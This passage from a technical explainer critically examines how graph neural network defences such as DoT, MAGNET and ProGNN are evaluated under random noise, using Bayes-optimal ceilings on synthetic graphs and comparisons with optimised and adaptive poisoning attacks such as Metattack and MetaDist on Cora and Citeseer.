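The table gives the GCN's mean accuracy over ten runs. The noise was the nominal 25% on both features and edges.

| Graph and denoising | Cora | Citeseer | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph, no denoising | 82.2% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Noisy graph, no denoising | 54.3% | 34.2% | 62.3% |
| Noisy graph, DoT | 65.0% | 48.2% | 65.0% |
| Noisy graph, feature cleaning only | 63.8% | 45.1% | 64.7% |
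| Noisy graph, edge cleaning only | 53.2% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| Noisy graph, plain smoothing | 54.6% | 34.7% | 63.2% |

The 41% is a relative gain, calculated by dividing the 13.9-percentage-point gain on Citeseer by the noisy accuracy of 34.2%. A gain of 41 percentage points would put DoT at about 75%, higher than the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph.

An alternative is the recovered share, which divides the gain by the accuracy that the noise removed:

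recovered share = (denoised − noisy) / (clean − noisy).

It is 0 if the defence does nothing and 1 if it restores clean accuracy. The next table compares the measures, calculated before rounding.

| Measure | Cora | Citeseer | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to noise | 27.9 | 38.1 | 16.6 |
| Points regained with DoT | 10.7 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| Relative gain | 20% | 41% | 4% |
| Recovered share | 38% | 37% | 16% |

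DoT looks twice as effective on Citeseer as on Cora by relative gain, although it recovered almost the same share of the lost accuracy on both. Relative gain grows as the noisy baseline falls, so an experimenter can inflate it by adding more noise. An 8-point gain would count as 40% if the noise had first lowered accuracy to 20%.

The recovered share is the least misleading measure, provided the three accuracies are reported with it. It is unstable when the noise lowers accuracy by only a point or two, because chance variation can then be as large as the loss. It also includes any improvement from the defence that has nothing to do with noise. DoT adds computation and tunable settings to the network, and it replaces the activation function after the first convolution. Zhou and colleagues do not report DoT's accuracy on the clean graphs, so their results don't show whether these changes help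 when there is no noise to remove.

Wiki-CS articles have many neighbours, so the first convolution averages away much of the feature noise before DoT receives its input. The remaining noise may be harder to remove, so the low share there doesn't necessarily mean that DoT works badly on this dataset.

### Cleaning features or edges alone

Feature cleaning alone produced 89% of DoT's gain on Cora, 78% on Citeseer and 89% on Wiki-CS. Edge cleaning alone lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Cora and raised it by 1.0 on Citeseer and 0.3 on Wiki-CS. If the ten runs were independent, both increases are less than twice their standard error, so they could easily be due to chance.

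Plain smoothing added less than a point on every graph, so more averaging doesn't explain the gain from feature cleaning. That gain seems to depend on removing small fluctuations without flattening large differences.

Edge cleaning helped more when the features were cleaned too. On Citeseer it added 1.0 points by itself and 3.1 points on top of feature cleaning. On Cora it lowered the score by 1.1 points by itself but raised it by 1.1 on top of feature cleaning. This is probably because DoT infers connections from the features, which doesn't work well when they are very noisy. Tuning may also account for some of the difference, since the full DoT has more settings to search than either part alone. *Joint Graph Rewiring and Feature Denoising via Spectral Resonance* (Linkerhägner et al., 2025) also combines the two tasks.

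### Why did edge cleaning do so little?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that edge noise becomes feature noise after one graph convolution, because a false edge mixes the wrong neighbour's features into a node. A layer that cleans the hidden features therefore deals with both kinds of noise.

A short calculation shows how far this can be true. Let primes mark the noisy versions of the averaging matrix Â and the features X, and hold the first layer's weights W₀ fixed. Leaving out the activation function, the error in the hidden features is

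H′ − H = Â′(X′ − X)W₀ + (Â′ − Â)XW₀.

The first term comes from the noisy features and the second from the noisy edges. Both are errors in the hidden features, as the explanation requires. However, feature cleaning alone leaves the false edges in place, so the second convolution averages over them again.

A simpler explanation is that the feature noise may have been much stronger than the edge noise. Only 12.5% of the edges in the noisy graphs were false, whereas with a 25% flip rate, fewer than 4% of the words recorded for a Cora paper would be true. In Yang and colleagues' test, 25% binary noise on the features alone lowered a GCN's score by about 21 points on Cora and 31 on Citeseer. Zhou and colleagues' combined noise lowered scores by 28 and 38 points. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the features caused around three quarters or more of the loss.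 Cleaning the features would then produce most of the gain even if it did nothing about the edges.

Results with other networks somewhat support this. Zhou and colleagues also added DoT to GAT and to two framelet networks from Zheng and colleagues, one using ReLU and the other using shrinkage, which sets small framelet coefficients to zero. On Wiki-CS, where averaging removes more of the feature noise, feature cleaning alone and edge cleaning alone gave similar gains in all three networks: 2.0 and 1.9 points with GAT, 0.8 and 0.6 with ReLU, and 0.1 and 0.4 with shrinkage. The GCN is an exception, with gains of 2.4 and 0.3. All these differences are small, so this is weak evidence.

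The original explanation has some support too. Zheng and colleagues varied feature noise and edge noise separately on citation graphs. Their shrinkage network has no component for cleaning edges, yet it was more accurate than a GCN and a GAT under most levels of edge noise. Feature cleaning may therefore help against false edges, but they didn't compare it with an edge-cleaning method, so their test can't show whether feature cleaning alone is enough.

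### The runs with only one kind of noise

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues applied 50% noise to either the features or the edges and left the other clean. They present the results as box plots without a table of accuracies, so only the ranking of the methods is clear.

When the features were noisy and the edges were clean, feature cleaning alone did best and DoT came second. Edge cleaning alone performed about as well as the undefended networks, and plain smoothing did badly. Zhou and colleagues attribute DoT's slight disadvantage to its edge penalty, which had little noise to remove.

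With noisy edges and clean features, DoT and edge cleaning alone both beat feature cleaning. This counts against the strong form of the original explanation. If a convolution simply turned edge noise into feature noise, feature cleaning should have worked just as well.

Zhou and colleagues reconcile the two experiments by saying that their explanation applies only to mild edge noise. They recommend including edge cleaning whenever the severity of the edge noise is unclear. But the second experiment both doubled the edge noise and removed the feature noise, so edge cleaning may have succeeded because there was more edge damage to repair, or because clean features made the false edges easier to recognise.

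A run with 25% edge noise and clean features would help separate these possibilities. If feature cleaning did as well as edge cleaning, that would support the idea that mild edge noise becomes feature noise. If edge cleaning did better, its poor result in the main experiment would more likely be due to the feature noise. A full comparison would test each of four versions of the layer (none, feature cleaning, edge cleaning, DoT) under each of four noise conditions (none, features, edges, both). These 16 combinations would include the missing test of DoT on clean graphs.

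### Would it have been better to ignore the graph or the text?

On clean Citeseer features, the MLP that Kipf and Welling trained scored 46.5% without using any edges. On noisy Citeseer, the undefended GCN scored 12 points less than the MLP, and the GCN with DoT scored only 1.7 points more. On Cora, the MLP scored 55.1%, about the same as the undefended GCN on the noisy graph and 10 points less than the GCN with DoT.

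This MLP had clean text, so these figures don't show that an MLP would have been a better choice on noisy Citeseer. Under a 25% flip rate, false words would far outnumber true ones. An MLP can't reduce that noise by averaging over neighbours, so it would probably do much worse than 46.5%. If "25%" instead meant changing a quarter of the words present, the MLP might lose little accuracy and beat the undefended GCN.

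The control still needed is the one described in the previous section, an MLP trained on the noisy features. There are three possible outcomes on Citeseer:

- If the MLP scores above 48.2%, discarding the graph works better than DoT.
- If it scores between 34.2% and 48.2%, the graph hurts an undefended GCN, but the GCN with DoT still beats ignoring it.
- If it scores below 34.2%, even the noisy graph helps the undefended GCN.

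Zheng and colleagues include the published MLP figures in their comparison. Four of these researchers also worked on the DoT paper, which has no MLP baseline.

A second useful control is label propagation, which ignores the text. It spreads labels from the labelled papers along the edges, so feature noise can't affect it. Kipf and Welling list its accuracy as 68.0% on clean Cora and 45.3% on clean Citeseer, taken from an earlier paper. The Cora figure is 3 points higher than DoT's 65.0% on the noisy graph. False edges would lower label propagation's accuracy, but if it stayed above 65.0%, ignoring the text would be a better defence on Cora than cleaning it.

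Small differences between these papers' results mean little, because Kipf and Welling used fixed sets of labelled nodes and Zhou and colleagues chose theirs at random. When Kipf and Welling switched to random splits, their GCN's accuracy on Citeseer fell from 70.3% to 67.9%, a larger change than DoT's lead over the clean-text MLP. For Wiki-CS, Mernyei and Cangea trained an MLP, but on the official splits, so their result isn't a suitable baseline either.

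### Which claims the data support

The results support the claim that DoT improves accuracy under this particular mixture of random noise when its settings are tuned for each dataset. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of graph and network, by 0.1 to 13.9 points. With networks other than the GCN, DoT recovered 23% to 39% of the lost accuracy on the citation graphs and 1% to 13% on Wiki-CS.

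The results also support using both penalties together when both kinds of noise are present. DoT beat feature cleaning alone in all twelve combinations, by 1.2 points on average, although its larger search may explain some of that margin. But with the shrinkage network on Wiki-CS, both plain smoothing and edge cleaning alone scored slightly higher than DoT.

The claim that random edge noise needs no separate treatment has much weaker support. It rests on a test in which feature noise probably caused most of the damage, and the results with 50% edge noise contradict it at that level. It is still untested whether DoT makes better use of a damaged dataset than a model that ignores the edges or the text.

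## Separating lost information from a weak model

Even with DoT, the GCN in the 2021 experiment stayed 17 points below its clean accuracy on Cora and 24 points below it on Citeseer. A better method might recover some of those points, but others may be impossible for any method to recover because the noise destroyed the words and citations needed for a correct prediction.

The four-paper example from the first section shows both a weak model and lost information. In the original graph, a GCN can separate papers 2 and 4 but an MLP can't, so the MLP's error is due to the model. After the edge swap, any model that doesn't already have one of their labels will misclassify one of the two papers.

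Let a be the accuracy of the model under test and b the best accuracy that any method could reach on the same graph. The model's loss then splits into two parts:

a(clean) − a(noisy) = [b(clean) − b(noisy)] + [(b(noisy) − a(noisy)) − (b(clean) − a(clean))].

The first bracket measures the lost information, and the second measures how much the model's own shortfall grows. A noise budget determines neither, so two graphs damaged at "25%" can lose the same accuracy for different reasons.

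Nobody knows the ceiling b for Cora or Citeseer, but every result sets a lower limit on it. For example, DoT's result on Citeseer shows that at least 14 of the 38 points the GCN lost were recoverable. Finding out how many more were recoverable requires an estimate of b.

### A denoiser that knows where the damage is

An experimenter who adds the noise knows exactly what changed and can give that information to a denoiser. The denoiser is then an oracle, a method with information that no real user would have. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), whose team overlaps with that of the 2021 experiment, tested such an oracle in *Robust Graph Representation Learning for Local Corruption Recovery*. They overwrote the features of randomly chosen nodes with those of a very dissimilar node, a harsher version of the row swap.

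Their method, MAGNET, first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and reconstructs them with help from the neighbours. MAGNET treats badly reconstructed entries as suspect. It records them in a mask M, which is 0 for suspect entries and 1 for all others, and then looks for clean features U that minimise

‖νFU‖ₚ + ½‖M ⊙ (U − X)‖_q^q.

The first term penalises rapidly varying patterns, as the penalty in DoT does. The second keeps U close to the recorded features X only where M is 1. Elsewhere, only the first term constrains U, so its values depend on the neighbourhood. The settings p and q determine how heavily the two terms weight large values relative to small ones.

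The table compares a GCN with three versions of MAGNET. One trusts every entry, one estimates the mask, and one receives the true mask.

| Graph and method | Cora | Citeseer | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 81.3% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| Damaged graph, GCN | 69.1% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Damaged graph, MAGNET trusting every entry | 75.9% | 59.2% | 70.8% |
| Damaged graph, MAGNET with estimated mask | 79.1% | 64.8% | 72.4% |
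| Damaged graph, MAGNET with true mask | 78.5% | 68.6% | 75.5% |

On Citeseer, the damage lowered the GCN's score by 14.2 points. Using the estimated mask recovered 7.2 of those points, and using the true mask recovered 11.0. On Wiki-CS, the score fell by 12.2 points, of which the estimated mask recovered 7.0 and the true mask 10.1. Most of the GCN's loss could therefore be repaired when the location of the damage was given, and about half could be repaired when it had to be estimated.

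The true-mask score is not a strict ceiling, and Zhou, Jiang and colleagues describe it only as the upper limit of their own model. On Wisconsin, the small web-page graph, it reached 65.7%, above the 56.5% on clean data. On Cora, the estimated mask identified only 60% of the corrupted entries, yet it appears to score higher than the true mask. That result is doubtful because the paper's separate comparison of penalty settings lists no estimated-mask score on Cora above 76.8%.

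The settings p and q matter as much as the mask. On Citeseer, the true-mask score ranged from 64.3% to 68.6% across settings, and with p = 1 and q = 2, the true mask did no better than the estimated one.

An oracle can also be given too much information. Every feature in Cora and Citeseer is 0 or 1, so anyone who knows exactly which entries changed can flip them back and recover the clean data. If the true mask marks only those entries, the remaining gap to clean accuracy comes from how MAGNET repairs features, not from lost information. But when Gaussian noise is added to every feature, the mask is useless because it marks everything.

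The idea works better for edges. After deleting 679 true edges from Cora and inserting 679 false ones, an experimenter can remove the false edges and train a GCN on the 4,750 true edges that remain. The accuracy this recovers is how much that GCN would gain from perfect detection of false edges. The rest of its accuracy loss comes from the deleted edges.

### A graph whose best classifier is known

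The ceiling is easier to calculate on a synthetic graph, because the experimenter knows the process that generated it. The *contextual stochastic block model* (CSBM) is a standard way to generate such graphs. In its simplest form, each node independently has an equal chance of being in class A or B. The node's features come from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and with a lower probability q if they don't.

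K is the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations of the features. At K = 0.1 the features are almost useless for telling the classes apart, and at K = 5 they are almost enough to identify the class. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class from the process that generates the data. A classifier that always chooses the more likely class is called Bayes-optimal, and no classifier can do better on average.

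For example, let p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, with classes of equal size, and suppose the classifier knows the class of every node except one. Each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds that this node is in A by p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)), or about 4.2, and each neighbour in B divides them by the same factor. A neighbour therefore raises or lowers the natural log of the odds by 1.44. The node's features also contribute to the log-odds, adding 0.5 for a typical class-A node at K = 1.

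The next table shows such a node as it gains false edges to B. The node starts with three neighbours in A and one in B.

| False edges | Neighbours in A and B | Log-odds for A | Probability of A | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 3.38 | 97% | A |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1.94 | 87% | A |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 0.50 | 62% | A |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | −0.94 | 28% | B |

The node still belongs to class A after the third false edge, but a classifier that sees only the damaged graph should now choose B. A better model would avoid this error only by luck.

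### How often can an edge change alter the right answer?

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, used the CSBM to check a common assumption in attack research, that edge changes within a small budget leave a node's correct label unchanged. Their graphs had 1,000 nodes, 21 features and the values of p and q above, chosen to match the average numbers of same-class and different-class neighbours in Cora. They generated ten graphs for each value of K. They trained models on a clean graph, then added new nodes one at a time and changed edges only at the new node. This was therefore an evasion test with a separate budget for each target.

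The correct label here is defined as the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer. The table gives the share of target nodes for which that answer changed when the whole budget was used on edges to the other class.

| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, features only | 50.8% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy, features and edges | 89.7% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
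| Answer changes with 1 edge | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Answer changes with 4 edges | 76.5% | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Answer changes with as many edges as the node's degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Answer changes with degree plus two edges | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The 99.4% at K = 1 follows almost directly from the size of the budget. If a node's neighbours all share its class, the budget is large enough to give it two more neighbours from the other class than from its own, which contributes −2.88 to the log-odds. At K = 1, fewer than 1% of nodes have features strong enough to outweigh that. The figure also shows only what is possible within the budget, and many other changes of the same size would not change the answer.

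### Over-robustness

The usual measure of robustness counts the edge changes that leave a model's prediction the same, even if those changes alter the right answer. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it agrees with the best classifier on the clean graph but keeps its prediction after an edge change that alters the best classifier's answer. In an adversarial example, the model's prediction changes even though the best classifier's answer stays the same.

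They measured how many edge changes each prediction withstood, relative to the node's degree, and what share of this robustness lay beyond the point where the best answer changed. They allowed at most as many changes as the node's degree, and the false edges connected it to nodes of the other class with similar features. At K = 0.5, the share was 30.3% for a GCN, between 29% and 33% for all six graph networks they tested, and 13.7% for label propagation. Applying label propagation to the GCN's output lowered the GCN's share to 20.9% and raised its accuracy.

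The size of the effect depends on the attack. With Nettack, an optimised attack, the GCN's share fell to 11.4% because its predictions changed sooner. Weak perturbations can reverse a ranking. When the false edges connected to random nodes of the other class, as in the insertion half of DICE, label propagation looked like the least robust method by the usual count. When Gosch and colleagues counted only changes that left the best answer intact, it was the most robust for K up to 0.5. Random edge noise is weaker still, so a ranking based on it could also be reversed.

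They also prove that, for a newly added node, the Bayes-optimal classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. The most accurate classifier in this setting is therefore also as robust as it should be, and a more robust one would have to ignore evidence.

### From one node to random noise across a graph

Random noise rarely adds several false edges to the same node. At the 2021 noise level, only about 1.4% of Cora papers gain three or more. The 99.4% therefore doesn't measure how often random noise changes the right answer.

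The method does carry over, because one can recalculate the ceiling after the noise. Replacing a share r of the edges with random ones moves p and q towards their average:

p′ = (1 − r)p + r(p + q)/2 and q′ = (1 − r)q + r(p + q)/2.

Applying Bayes' rule with these new values at K = 1, again with all other labels known, gives the following ceilings.

| False share of edges | Log-odds per neighbour | Best possible accuracy |
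|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.44 | 91.4% |
| 12.5% | 1.21 | 88.6% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 85.4% |

The edge noise in the 2021 experiment, 12.5% false edges, would lower the best classifier's accuracy on this graph by less than three points. Even on the clean graphs, the GCN that Gosch and colleagues trained scored 81.2%, ten points below the best classifier.

The middle column shows that the best classifier gives each edge less weight when the graph is noisy. Suppose a node's features contribute 1.3 in favour of A, and it has one more neighbour in B than in A. On a clean graph the extra neighbour contributes 1.44 in favour of B, so the best answer is B. With 12.5% false edges it contributes less than 1.3, so the best answer is A. A model trained on the poisoned data that predicts A would be right, but it would look over-robust if compared with the best classifier for the clean graph. The reference classifier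 therefore has to match the noise level.

These ceilings assume that nearly all labels are known, but Cora's usual split reveals 5% of them. *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2023) covers the case with few labels. In its model, a graph has N nodes with mean degree d, and two nodes are connected with probability (d + λ√d)/N if they share a class and (d − λ√d)/N if they don't, so λ measures how informative the edges are. Replacing a share r of the real edges with random ones multiplies λ by 1 − r.

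The information in the graph grows with λ², so 12.5% false edges remove 23% of it and 25% remove 44%. For the values of p and q above, λ² falls from 1.48 to 1.13 and then to 0.83. When λ² is below 1, no method can do better than guessing if it has only the edges and no labels. Informative features lower this threshold. When some labels are known, there is no sharp threshold, and the best achievable accuracy falls gradually.

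Duranthon and Zdeborová also provide an algorithm in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly update each other's class probabilities. They conjecture that it reaches the best accuracy achievable in practice on large graphs. It takes about a minute to run on 30,000 nodes. An experimenter can run it on a synthetic graph before and after adding the noise, train a GCN on both versions, and use the results to calculate both bracketed terms in the formula at the start of this section.

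Their own tests already come close to this. A randomly rewired CSBM graph is statistically the same as one generated with a smaller λ, so their plots of accuracy against λ also show how accuracy falls as random edge poisoning becomes more severe. With 10% of labels known, the graph networks scored at least about 10% below the algorithm on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), except where the classes were very well separated. The gap was larger at small λ. More edge noise would therefore lower the best achievable accuracy and also leave these networks further below it.

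Part of that shortfall depends on the model's design. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, calculated the accuracy of a simplified GCN with one layer of trained weights. It fell far short of the optimum with a single averaging step but could come close with many, provided each step kept enough of the node's earlier features to prevent the averaging from erasing the differences between nodes.

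### Why ignoring the edges looks robust

An MLP's predictions don't depend on the edges, so its severity curve for edge noise is flat. A model that assigns every node to the same class is just as robust to edge noise, and it is also robust to feature noise.

In the tests by Gosch and colleagues, the MLP, which ignores edges, scored 64.6% at K = 1, compared with 81.2% for the GCN. The GCN could lose 16 points to edge noise and still beat the MLP. At K = 5 the MLP scored 99.0% and the GCN 96.0%, so ignoring the edges worked better even without noise. It can also become the better choice as noise increases. Duranthon and Zdeborová found that at small λ, logistic regression on the features alone beat the graph networks, which may have relied too much on edges that carried little information.

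A flat curve is therefore a merit only if the edges add little to what the features already reveal.

### From synthetic to real graphs

Over-robustness remains a conjecture on real graphs because nobody knows the best classifier. But Gosch and colleagues found that GCN predictions on Cora-ML withstand a surprising number of false edges, with a median of more than ten for nodes with a single neighbour. Adding label propagation greatly reduced the most extreme cases and hardly affected accuracy.

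Another explanation is that the text of those papers is enough to determine their topic, as the features are at K = 5. In that case, the predictions should not change. This is unlikely to be true of most papers if Cora-ML resembles Cora, where Azizpour and colleagues' MLP scored almost 12 points lower than their GCN. It may still be true of many papers with the most stable predictions.

Graphs generated by the simple CSBM also have almost none of the triangles that help a defence recognise false edges in real citation graphs. Experiments on a synthetic graph fitted to Cora's degree and homophily may therefore underestimate how much accuracy a defence can recover on Cora itself after edge noise.

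## Testing the same defence with stronger attacks

DoT raised accuracy on randomly damaged graphs. An attacker would choose which edges to change, and could do far more damage with the same number of changes.

### Why random noise rarely finds the harmful edges

At the 2021 noise level, the experimenter adds 679 false edges to Cora. About 3.66 million pairs of papers are unconnected, so the procedure has about a 0.02% chance of joining any given pair. A paper gains 0.5 false edges on average, of which about 0.41 lead to papers on other topics. About 0.1% of papers, or roughly two in the whole graph, should gain four or more of these cross-topic edges.

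Four false edges are enough to matter because the average Cora paper has only four real neighbours. In Gosch and colleagues' synthetic graphs, connecting a node to four nodes of the other class could change the best possible classification for two thirds of the nodes when the features were moderately informative.

An attacker can cause this deliberately. Each edge adds a neighbour to two papers, so 679 edges between well-chosen papers on different topics can give 339 papers, an eighth of the graph, four false neighbours each. The attacker could instead target the 140 labelled papers that the model learns from, giving them almost five false neighbours each on average.

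Even repeating the random test many times is very unlikely to produce the worst arrangement of noise. The chance that a single draw contains four particular false edges is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

### What the attacker knows

Stronger tests differ from random noise mainly in what the person choosing the edges knows.

| Test | Information used to choose the edges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only which edges exist | The 2021 experiment |
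| Label-aware | The true class of every node | DICE |
| Transfer | The graph, the features, the training labels and a substitute model | Metattack computed on a GCN, then used on a defended model |
| Adaptive | The same data and every detail of the defence | An attack computed on the defended model itself |

Papers often call the transfer setting "grey-box", because the attacker sees the data but not the model. The substitute model is called a surrogate.

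Knowing how a model learns from the graph helps an attacker more than knowing extra labels. DICE uses the labels of the test nodes, which are normally hidden from Metattack, yet it does much less harm. Zügner and Günnemann also tested Metattack with all the true labels, and the attack was weaker. With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN on Cora-ML misclassified 21.0% of the nodes, compared with 24.5% when Metattack used predicted labels for the test nodes.

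### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

An optimised poisoning attack looks for the damaged graph A′ that makes the model worst after training:

maximise over A′: L_attack( f(A′, X; θ\*) ),

where θ\* minimises L_train( f(A′, X; θ) ) and ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ.

Here f is the model, L_train is the usual training error and L_attack is the error the attacker wants to increase. The inner level of the problem is ordinary training on the graph the attacker supplies, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of that graph. An evasion attack has only the outer level, because the model is already trained.

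An attacker can't test every possible set of changes. With a 5% budget, or 271 changes, there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ possible sets of changes to Cora, and evaluating each one would require training a new model. Practical attacks use gradients instead. They treat the entries of A as continuous numbers and calculate how a small change in each one would affect the attacker's loss.

For poisoning, this gradient has two parts:

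dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ) · (dθ/dA).

The first part is the effect of an edge on the predictions while the weights stay fixed. The second is its effect on the weights that training produces. To calculate this second part, the attack has to trace the influence of each edge back through every training step.

Metattack does this with a simplified two-layer GCN that has no ReLU. It first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes. It then repeats four steps:

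1. Train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps.
2. Calculate the gradient G of the attacker's loss for every pair of nodes, measuring the loss against the guessed labels.
3. Score each pair (u, v) as G_uv · (1 − 2A_uv).
4. Insert or delete the edge with the highest score, unless the attack's constraints forbid the change.

The factor 1 − 2A_uv is 1 for an unconnected pair and −1 for an existing edge. For example, an unconnected pair with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.3, and an edge with a gradient of −0.5 scores 0.5, so Metattack would delete the edge first.

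The attack depends on its effect through training. Zügner and Günnemann tested a version that keeps only the direct effect. At a 5% budget on Cora-ML, this version raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 17.2%, while DICE raised it to 18.0% and the full attack to 24.5%. On Citeseer, the full attack at a 5% budget made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the graph.

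About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and 71% were insertions between different classes. The change in homophily can't explain why Metattack does more harm than DICE. If Cora-ML has a homophily of about 0.8, Metattack would lower it by roughly 2.7 points at a 5% budget, and DICE would lower it by 2.5. Metattack's advantage must therefore come mostly from the particular pairs of nodes it chooses. Zügner and Günnemann found only slight statistical differences between the inserted edges and real ones, and did not establish what makes the inserted edges so harmful.

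Metattack never reverses an earlier change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this limitation by giving every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped. At each step, it shifts all the probabilities to increase the attacker's loss, then adjusts them so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. Finally, it draws several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most harmful one within the budget.

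PGD was designed for models with fixed weights, but an experimenter can still use it for poisoning by training a new model on the graph it produces. Mujkanovic and colleagues also combined PGD with Metattack's method of computing gradients through training. The resulting attack, Meta-PGD, was often stronger than Metattack.

### Random noise and optimised attacks at the same budget

In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) compared random noise with a range of attacks, changing 5% of the edges each time. They computed the optimised attacks on a GCN, then trained new models on the damaged graphs. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

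| Edge changes | GCN on Cora | GCN on Citeseer | GAT on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 84.4% |
| Random | 81.8% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| DICE | 82.4% | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 83.7% | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| PGD, margin loss | 80.5% | 70.0% | 82.1% |
| Metattack | 75.2% | 68.3% | 80.6% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 78.6% |

On Cora, random noise lowered the GCN's score by 1.0 points, Metattack by 7.5, and MetaDist, the paper's new attack, by 15.5. On Citeseer, MetaDist did about 32 times as much harm as random noise.

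PGD with a cross-entropy loss did no harm to the GCN. Someone who ran only that attack could easily conclude that an undefended GCN is robust. The attack probably failed because of its loss. If q is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has size 2(1 − q). That is 1.9 for a node the model already gets badly wrong (q = 0.05) and only 1.0 for an undecided node (q = 0.5). The attack therefore uses much of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified.

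MetaDist uses a loss that concentrates on undecided nodes. It compares a "student" model trained on the damaged graph with a "teacher" that started on the clean graph and adapts slowly, and it looks for edges that make their predictions diverge. Peng and Xu measured the difference with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the attack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 67.2%. When they used the ordinary divergence instead, accuracy was 75.0%, so the same model looked more robust because one term in the attack had changed.

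Random noise did slightly more harm than DICE on Cora, by 0.6 points, although DICE should be harsher. Peng and Xu trained each model with ten seeds but do not mention repeating the noise draws, so the difference could come from the particular edges drawn.

The GAT column shows that an attack can be much weaker against a model it wasn't designed for. On Cora, MetaDist lowered the GCN's score by 15.5 points but the GAT's by only 5.8, even though both models trained on the same damaged graph. The smaller drop doesn't mean that GAT is more robust, because the attack's edges were selected to harm a GCN, and an attack computed on a GAT might use different ones.

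Defended models raise the same difficulty. On Cora, MetaDist lowered the accuracy of ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph, from 85.0% to 78.7%. The GCN lost much more accuracy, but MetaDist used no information about ProGNN, so ProGNN's smaller loss could mean either that the defence works or that the attack was aimed at the wrong model.

Any such comparison needs to account for each attack's budget, the share of edges it changes. Shanthamallu and colleagues changed only 1% to 10% of the edges with Metattack, less than with random noise or DICE, because they considered Metattack so powerful. A reader who compares their accuracies across attacks without matching the budgets will underestimate Metattack.

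### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues set out to distinguish between these two explanations. They surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them by strategy and chose seven prominent ones before running any experiments. They then designed a separate attack for each of the seven.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | How the adaptive attack deals with it |
|---|---|---|
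| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | Uses only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix | Favours edges that these patterns preserve |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph together with the model's weights | Leaves out one penalty when computing gradients and attacks several trained copies |
| GRAND | Trains on many copies of the data with random features removed | Uses one copy per step, fixes the random seed and starts from a graph that harmed ProGNN |
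| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Computes gradients even for edges the defence would remove |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and plays down uncertain features | Applies a standard gradient attack with a numerical correction |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Extends the median's distance calculation to all nodes, so that possible new edges also get a gradient |

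They left out adversarial training, in which a model trains on worst-case variations of the clean graph. When the dataset is poisoned, only the poisoned graph is available to vary, so this training could even reinforce the damage.

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph labelled "Cora ML". Despite its name, that graph has the same numbers of nodes, edges and features as the largest component of ordinary Cora, so its results are comparable with others on that component. Global attacks changed up to 15% of the edges. An attack on a single node could change up to twice as many edges as the node had neighbours. As a non-adaptive comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and transferred them to each defence.

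They tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN to withstand adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. The tuned GCN had 64 hidden units instead of 16 and no dropout.

Their main result is that adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. For global attacks, robustness is measured as the area between the model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of an MLP, so a 40% drop in robustness is not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. The area ends at the budget where the curve falls to the MLP's level, because discarding the graph would be the better defence from there on.

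Suppose the MLP scores 60%. Under one attack, a defended model's accuracy falls linearly from 84% to 60% as the budget grows from 0 to 10%. Under a stronger attack, it falls linearly to 60% at a budget of 6%. The area between the model's accuracy curve and the MLP's score falls from 120 to 72, a 40% loss of robustness by this measure. At a 3% budget, though, the model's accuracies under the two attacks are 76.8% and 72.0%, less than five points apart.

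Under the strongest attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers had reported. Results also depended on the dataset. GRAND, for instance, was more robust on Citeseer than on Cora.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might do more damage. Researchers have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, but these attacks on the defences were new. The measured values may therefore overestimate the defences' robustness more than the GCN's.

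### How an attack broke SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its 50 or so strongest patterns. Its designers noticed that Nettack mostly disturbs the weak patterns, so discarding those should also remove the false edges.

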